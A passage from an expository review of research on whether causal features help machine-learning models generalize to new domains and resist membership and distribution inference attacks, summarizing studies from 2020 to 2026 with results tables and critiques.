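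In this comparison, CACM had information about the attributes that the other methods lacked, and the researchers selected all models using validation data that resembled the test domain. In general, the data alone cannot reveal which relation holds. The generalization claim therefore requires more knowledge than it did in 2020, because a user must now know how the spurious features arise as well as that the causes are stable.

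### Causal features on real records

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared known causes with all available features on real data, which none of these experiments had done. Its first version was titled *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*. The paper covered 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with natural domains. Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort each task's features into groups. In the diabetes task, they labeled education and former smoking "causal". They labeled obesity "arguably causal", since diabetes treatment can also affect weight, and high blood pressure "anti-causal", an effect of the disease.

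They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models using all features had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, these models also lost significantly less accuracy than causal models when moved to a new domain. The causal model had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where it predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. IRM and similar methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

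Some of the causal sets were very small. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt counted 5 features as causal out of 7,491, and in seven tasks the causal models often did little more than predict the majority label. The comparison therefore mixes causality with the amount of information. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test, and they came much closer. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, report accuracy for the same groups of features, in familiar and then in new domains:

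| Method | Causal (%) | Arguably causal (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.2 → 69.9 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 85.2 → 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 → 69.7 | 81.9 → 73.8 | 83.6 → 73.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 → 61.2 | 68.2 → 63.0 | 71.2 → 64.9 |

The narrow causal sets lost the most in the first two rows. With the neural network, the arguably causal set did slightly better in new domains than the full set of features, which is weak evidence of the expected benefit.

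Nastl and Hardt stress that their results don't contradict the theory. The theorem they consider guarantees the lowest possible worst-case error when the features include all the causes and interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. The 2020 bound on error in a new domain is also a worst-case result. Neither result guarantees a lower error in a typical new domain.

In the earlier regression example, the model with exposure alone had an error of 10 in every hospital, while the model with both inputs had an error of about 0.9 in an unchanged hospital and 18 in one that suppressed the symptom. The exposure model has the lower worst-case error, but its average error is lower only if more than about 52% of hospitals suppress the symptom. The model with both inputs will therefore do better on a benchmark made up mostly of mild shifts, which does not contradict the worst-case theorem.

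### Missing causes and mild benchmarks

Replies to these findings dispute what the 16 tasks tested. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between domains. The relation changed most for many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income prediction task, and barely changed for many non-causal features. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables affected the outcome, so the assumptions of the causal theory did not hold.

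That is a fair defence of the theory, but it also implies that the theory is hard to apply. If careful researchers with the literature at hand cannot assemble a stable set of causes for income or health coverage, an ordinary user is unlikely to.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise, with s = 1 in training. The model with all features predicted better when s stayed at 1, and the model with only x predicted better when s became −1. If x and r are unrelated, a short calculation shows that the model with only x does better once s falls below one half. Because r also helps produce y in this equation, the simulation shows the value of stable features but provides little evidence about causal features as such.

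Hidden causes may also explain why extra features help. In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy and colleagues describe an unmeasured variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome, and whose distribution differs between domains. If immune status is missing from the records, for example, a non-causal feature that tracks it can make the prediction more stable. They report that real datasets show the kinds of shift that hidden confounding would produce, though other changes, such as a looser standard of diagnosis, could also produce them.

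Researchers have also asked whether the usual benchmarks can reveal a causal model's advantage at all. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark can do so only if the spurious correlations reverse or become much weaker in the test domain. The models that are most accurate on familiar data are then no longer reliably the most accurate on new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading datasets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and found that in most of them, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data still rose together.

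Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will score well at any hospital whose images were taken after treatment, but fail on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Average accuracy on a test set can hide failures caused by spurious correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of examples on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Because the search targeted this pattern, finding some examples is unsurprising, but groups that large are hard to dismiss.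 They show that relying on spurious features harms performance on existing benchmarks, but not whether a causal model would do better on the same examples.

A hospital that can label a few of its own patients' records need not decide in advance which features to use. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study linear regression with plentiful data from old domains and a few labelled records from the new one. They use causal knowledge to list feature sets that may be stable, such as exposure alone or exposure with fever, and the new records to help choose among the resulting models. For two candidates, the number of new records needed grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new domain. The method also needs a minimum number of new records, which grows with the number of features.

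Kostin and colleagues prove that with far fewer than 1/Δ records, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate. Ignoring constants, a Δ of 0.1 requires about ten labelled patients and a Δ of 0.001 about a thousand, though picking the wrong model then makes a difference of only 0.001. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions have changed a lot.

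## New tests of the privacy claim, 2021 to the present

The 2020 paper argued that privacy follows from generalization. If so, a method that does better in unfamiliar domains should also leak less about its training data. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) tested this prediction in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* and found that it often holds, but not reliably.

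### A more accurate model that leaks more

They compared six training methods on rotated digits and rotated clothing images: ERM, IRM, CSD, MatchDG, Random-Match and Perfect-Match. CSD splits the weights of a network's last layer into a part common to all domains and parts specific to each, and predicts with the common part. Random-Match and Perfect-Match are variants of MatchDG that use the same penalty, but Random-Match applies it to random same-class pairs and Perfect-Match to the true pairs.

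The attack needs only a record's loss. The attacker averages the losses of some known training records and calls any record with a loss below that average a member. Members came from the training angles (15° to 75°) and non-members from the test angles (0° and 90°).

Perfect-Match had the highest accuracy at the new angles and the lowest attack accuracy in every setting. Random-Match did not fit this pattern, because it was more accurate at the new angles than IRM but attacks on it succeeded more often. All the methods fitted the training data about equally well, so Random-Match also had a smaller generalization gap than IRM.

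Mahajan and colleagues explain this with two hypothetical loss distributions. With two classes, a prediction is correct when the model gives the true class a probability above one half, which means a loss below 0.69. An attacker who labels low-loss records as training records can use a much lower cut-off. Suppose that models A and B both have losses spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 on their training records. On new records, model A's losses fall in the same range 70% of the time, and its predictions are wrong the other 30%. Model B's losses on new records are all between 0.3 and 0.6, so its predictions are always right. With a cut-off of 0.1, the attacker is 100% accurate on B but only 65% accurate on A. Comparing average losses would not have revealed the danger either, because if each of A's mistakes has a loss of 2, its average loss on new records is about 0.64, compared with 0.45 for B.

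### Stable features as the explanation

The study replaced the broad claim with a narrower one, that a model leaks less the more it relies on stable features, whichever method produced it. For the rotated images, the evidence is mean rank, which measures how close a network places two images of the same object. Mean rank and attack accuracy put the methods in the same order on both datasets, with two, three or five training angles. Random-Match had a worse mean rank than ERM or IRM, which would explain why it leaked more.

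The slab data, which pair a simple but unreliable input with a stable banded one, allowed a more direct check. This time the simple input was corrupt in 20% or 90% of test records. Mahajan and colleagues added an "oracle" model that was not given the simple input's values and so could learn only the bands. To measure how much the other models relied on the simple input, they replaced its values with random ones and checked how much performance fell. Models that relied on it less were harder to attack in both test domains.

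With 20% corruption, the oracle was less accurate than ERM but also harder to attack. Mahajan and colleagues therefore propose attack accuracy as a measure of feature quality, to use alongside accuracy when choosing between models. But in a supplement they note that the gap between training and test accuracy also tracked attack accuracy on these data. The slab experiment shows that accuracy in a new domain can mislead, but it does not separate the effect of stable features from that of a small generalization gap.

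They also trained ERM and Perfect-Match with differential privacy, at values of ε from 1 to 10. At equal ε, Perfect-Match was consistently more accurate in new domains, and much more accurate on clothing at the higher values. On digits, attacks on Perfect-Match trained without noise did about as well as attacks on it at ε = 5 or 10. ERM, however, was much easier to attack without noise than at any ε tested.

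Perfect-Match used the true pairs in training and ERM did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stable features. The matching penalty also makes each image's effect on training depend on its partner, while the standard calculation of ε treats records separately. The paper does not explain how the researchers handled this, so equal reported values of ε may not mean equal privacy guarantees.

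The study also corrected the 2020 paper, which had used IRM to represent a causal model. Mahajan and colleagues write that IRM does not always learn stable features, and that none of the methods designed to learn them did so fully. An experiment with coloured digits shows how far they could fall short. The researchers coloured digits with 70% probability, using colours that went with the digit's class. An attacker then tried to tell from a model's output whether the input image was coloured. All figures are percentages:

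| Method | Accuracy at new angles | Accuracy with colours shuffled | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2 | 25.3 | 97.7 |
| IRM | 95.4 | 25.4 | 97.9 |
| MatchDG | 95.5 | 25.5 | 95.3 |
| CSD | 96.6 | 42.9 | 92.4 |
| Random-Match | 96.8 | 28.9 | 83.0 |
| Perfect-Match | 95.7 | 93.4 | 69.9 |

Accuracy at new angles barely showed that five of the six methods depended heavily on colour. IRM was unlikely to avoid this dependence, because colour had the same relation to the class at every training angle. The paper gives 50% as the score for guessing, but if 70% of the attacker's images were coloured, always answering "coloured" would score 70%. The attack on Perfect-Match may therefore have recovered nothing. This attack reveals a feature of the image someone submits, not who was in the training data.

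Evidence from real chest X-rays is weaker. Nobody knows the true pairs for these images, so the researchers could not calculate mean rank. Attack accuracy followed the generalization gap when the test images came from the RSNA or NIH collections. On CheXpert, CSD had a larger gap than MatchDG but was about equally easy to attack. Mahajan and colleagues speculate that CSD had learned stable features, but say they cannot conclude anything about stable features from the X-rays. Their closing statement that stable features are what "guarantees" robustness therefore goes beyond their evidence, which is a correlation with proxies on artificial data.

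### What the attacks detect

Members and non-members came from different angles, so an attacker who can detect the angle from the loss will score well without learning anything about which digits were in the training set.

The 2020 results suggest that this kind of detection accounts for much of the measured leakage. As the Child dataset grew, attacks on the neural network fell to chance when non-members came from the same distribution, but rose to about 80% when they came from a shifted one. In the hospital example, the attacker could not tell A's training patients from A's other patients, so the 80% score must have come from telling A's patients from B's. A stronger attack might have found some memorization, but that would not explain why the score rose with more data. The rise makes sense if the network learned A's correlations more precisely, because B's patients would then stand out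 more.

Mahajan and colleagues also explain why stable features help in terms of shift, arguing that a model's losses change less when the inputs change if it uses stable features. That explains why records from a new domain stand out less, but not why one patient's presence in the training data would be harder to detect. An attacker who saw only the output of their X-ray models could identify an image's domain, meaning which of three collections it came from, 61.8% of the time for ERM and 57.1% for the hybrid matching method, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

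*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a standard confounding problem. It defines memorization as the causal effect of including a record in the training data. Training many models, each with or without a randomly chosen record, resembles a randomized trial. Comparing known members with non-members from elsewhere resembles an observational study, in which the two groups may also differ in other ways.

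Their correction reweights the non-members to resemble the members. A classifier estimates the probability π that a record with given features is a member, and each non-member gets a weight of π/(1 − π). In one experiment, 90% of members were clean images and 10% were noisy, while the non-members had the reverse mix. If the two groups are the same size, a clean non-member has π = 0.9 and gets a weight of 9, while a noisy one gets 1/9. Among 100 non-members, the 10 clean images then have a total weight of 90 and the 90 noisy ones a total weight of 10, which matches the members' mix.

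Even and colleagues measured the chance that a random member gets a higher attack score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column uses non-members from the same source as the members:

| Model and data | Uncorrected | Corrected | Same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, clean and noisy images | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-70m, White House press statement titles | above 0.95 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

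The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small language model, on titles from the Biden administration. The shifted non-members were titles from Trump's second term, so the attacker mostly detected the change of president. In a test on synthetic data, an uncorrected attack exceeded the limit that differential privacy places on membership inference, which would be impossible if the score measured only membership.

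The correction works only if the groups overlap, meaning that every kind of member could also have appeared among the non-members. The rotated digits fail this condition because no non-member had a training angle. A better test would use new digits at the training angles as non-members.

Tople and colleagues used shifted data because, once hospitals share a model, an attacker may well be choosing between patients from different places. Just learning that someone belongs to A's population can be harmful if A is, say, an HIV clinic. But the attacker needs the patient's record to query the model, and the record may already reveal the hospital. The relevant measure is therefore how much more an attacker can learn with the model than with the record alone.

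The confound is less of a problem for the proposal to use attacks to measure feature quality. An attack that detects shift may be a good test of whether features are stable, even if it is a poor test of memorization. But it requires labelled records from the new domain, so a hospital cannot use it until such records exist.

### Leakage about groups and institutions

In *Distribution inference risks* (2022), Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, including Tople, study leakage about the training distribution as a risk in its own right. In their version of the attack, several parties contribute data and the attacker tries to learn whether a particular party took part. The attacker knows what that party's data look like in general but does not have the exact records.

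They simulated four parties with 512 records each. One input caused the outcome in the same way for every party. A second input was an effect of the outcome, and its noise differed between parties. The researchers trained 1,024 networks of each type, some on all four parties' data and some on only the first three parties'. Attacks were much less accurate against a network that used only the cause than against an ERM network that used both inputs. IRM protected data almost as well as the causal network when the attacker could see the model's weights. When the attacker saw only outputs, IRM protected it less well than the causal network but still clearly better than ERM.

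This design avoids the problem of shifted non-members because the researchers changed the training data itself. It supports a privacy benefit from causal features for institutions, not for individual patients. The simulation also assumed that only the non-causal relation varied between parties, and the causal network again had fewer inputs. Even that network leaked a little, partly because the attacker could exploit the difference between training on 2,048 records and training on 1,536.

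In another experiment, the relation between inputs and outcome differed between the two populations a network might have been trained on. The networks that fitted their data better revealed more about which population the data came from. This matches the 2020 experiment, in which attack accuracy rose with sample size.

Federated learning also involves several parties. Each client, such as a hospital, trains on its own data and shares updates to a common model instead of records. Francis, Tenison and Rish (2021), in *Towards Causal Federated Learning For Enhanced Robustness and Privacy*, added IRM or random matching to such a system. They report test accuracy in new domains and the accuracy of membership attacks:

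| Data | ERM: test / attack (%) | Random matching: test / attack (%) | IRM: test / attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10.2 / 79.5 | 65.6 / 58.6 | 60.3 / 56.9 |
| Rotated digits | 82.9 / 85.2 | 90.2 / 68.3 | 89.1 / 64.4 |
| Rotated clothing | 71.6 / 78.2 | 74.6 / 57.6 | 73.9 / 55.7 |

Random matching was more accurate than IRM on all three datasets but also easier to attack, as in Mahajan and colleagues' study. Mahajan and colleagues also found that random matching learned stable features less well than ERM and leaked more, but in this study it leaked far less than ERM. This may be because random matching and IRM both fitted the training data less closely than ERM did. On rotated clothing, for instance, ERM was 82.3% accurate in training, random matching 72.1% and IRM 71.5%. The test domains were shifted in this study too, so the attacks may again have detected the domain.

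The system also creates a privacy risk, because clients send the server a representation and label for each record. Francis and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a variant in which the server instead gives clients a small shared dataset.

Later writers still relied on the broad claim. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, suggest that one federated method should resist inference attacks because it generalizes better, although its developers had not tested it against specific attacks. The 2021 study had found this inference from generalization to privacy unreliable. They do caution that the invariant features such methods find may not be causal.

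### Attacks with non-members from the same source

Two studies avoid the problem of shifted non-members by drawing members and non-members from the same data. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022), Baluta, Shen and colleagues, again including Tople, asked what makes attacks succeed. They trained image classifiers of different sizes, ran six attacks on them and used causal graphs to estimate the effect of each factor. They tested nine explanations from earlier work under each of two loss functions. Of the 18 resulting hypotheses, the analysis supported nine, refuted seven and left two undecided.

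A small example shows how a simple correlation can mislead. Across all the networks, a larger gap between training and test accuracy went with more successful attacks, but the relation was reversed within each of two clusters of similar networks. The estimated effect of the gap on attack accuracy was 0.47 in a direct comparison and 0.30 after adjusting for network size, which affects both the gap and attack accuracy.

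The accuracy gap affected an attack that trains several imitation models when the networks used cross-entropy loss, but not when they used squared error. Under cross-entropy, the attack was affected more by how much a network's predictions on new records varied with its training sample. Baluta and colleagues did not test causal features, but their result suggests another way a causal model could protect privacy. Its predictions may vary less from one training sample to another, as may those of any model with few inputs.

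In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) asked whether making a network less dependent on spurious features reduces leakage. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, mostly against a matching background. Only 56 training images show a waterbird against a land background. A network that relies on the background misclassifies many such birds, and can fit those 56 images only by memorizing them.

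Their attack, LiRA, trains many imitation models with and without a given record and checks which set the target model resembles more. On Waterbirds, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged about 3% of non-members, it identified 31% of members in the most exposed group but only 3% in a typical one. An average over the whole dataset would hide this difference. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, had also found that networks learn spurious correlations from very few examples and leak information about those examples.

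Zhang and colleagues then applied two remedies. DRO trains the network to minimize the loss of whichever group it predicts worst. DFR retrains only the last layer, on data with equal numbers from each group. The table shows test accuracy for the worst-predicted group and then the share of members in the exposed group that the attack correctly identified. The attack wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members, except on Waterbirds.

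| Data | ERM (%) | DRO (%) | DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 34.3 / 30.9 | 78.1 / 31.1 | 77.7 / 33.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 42.7 / 4.6 | 86.1 / 4.6 | 84.0 / 4.8 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 61.8 / 8.3 | 73.0 / 9.1 | 71.3 / 7.8 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 53.3 / 0.4 | 68.6 / 0.4 | 69.5 / 0.3 |

Accuracy for the worst group rose by 10 to 44 percentage points, while leakage barely changed. This is strong evidence that a remedy for spurious correlations does not necessarily protect privacy. DRO may even encourage memorization, because it puts more weight on fitting a few unusual records. On Waterbirds, it raised training accuracy for the worst group from 50% to 94%.

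This test does not refute the narrower claim about stable features, because neither remedy clearly made the networks learn different features. DFR changes only the last layer, and Zhang and colleagues found that DRO and ERM networks represented images in very similar ways. For a network that ignored the background, a waterbird over land would not be an unusual example, so the network might not memorize it. Testing that would require running the same attack on a model whose input images have no background.
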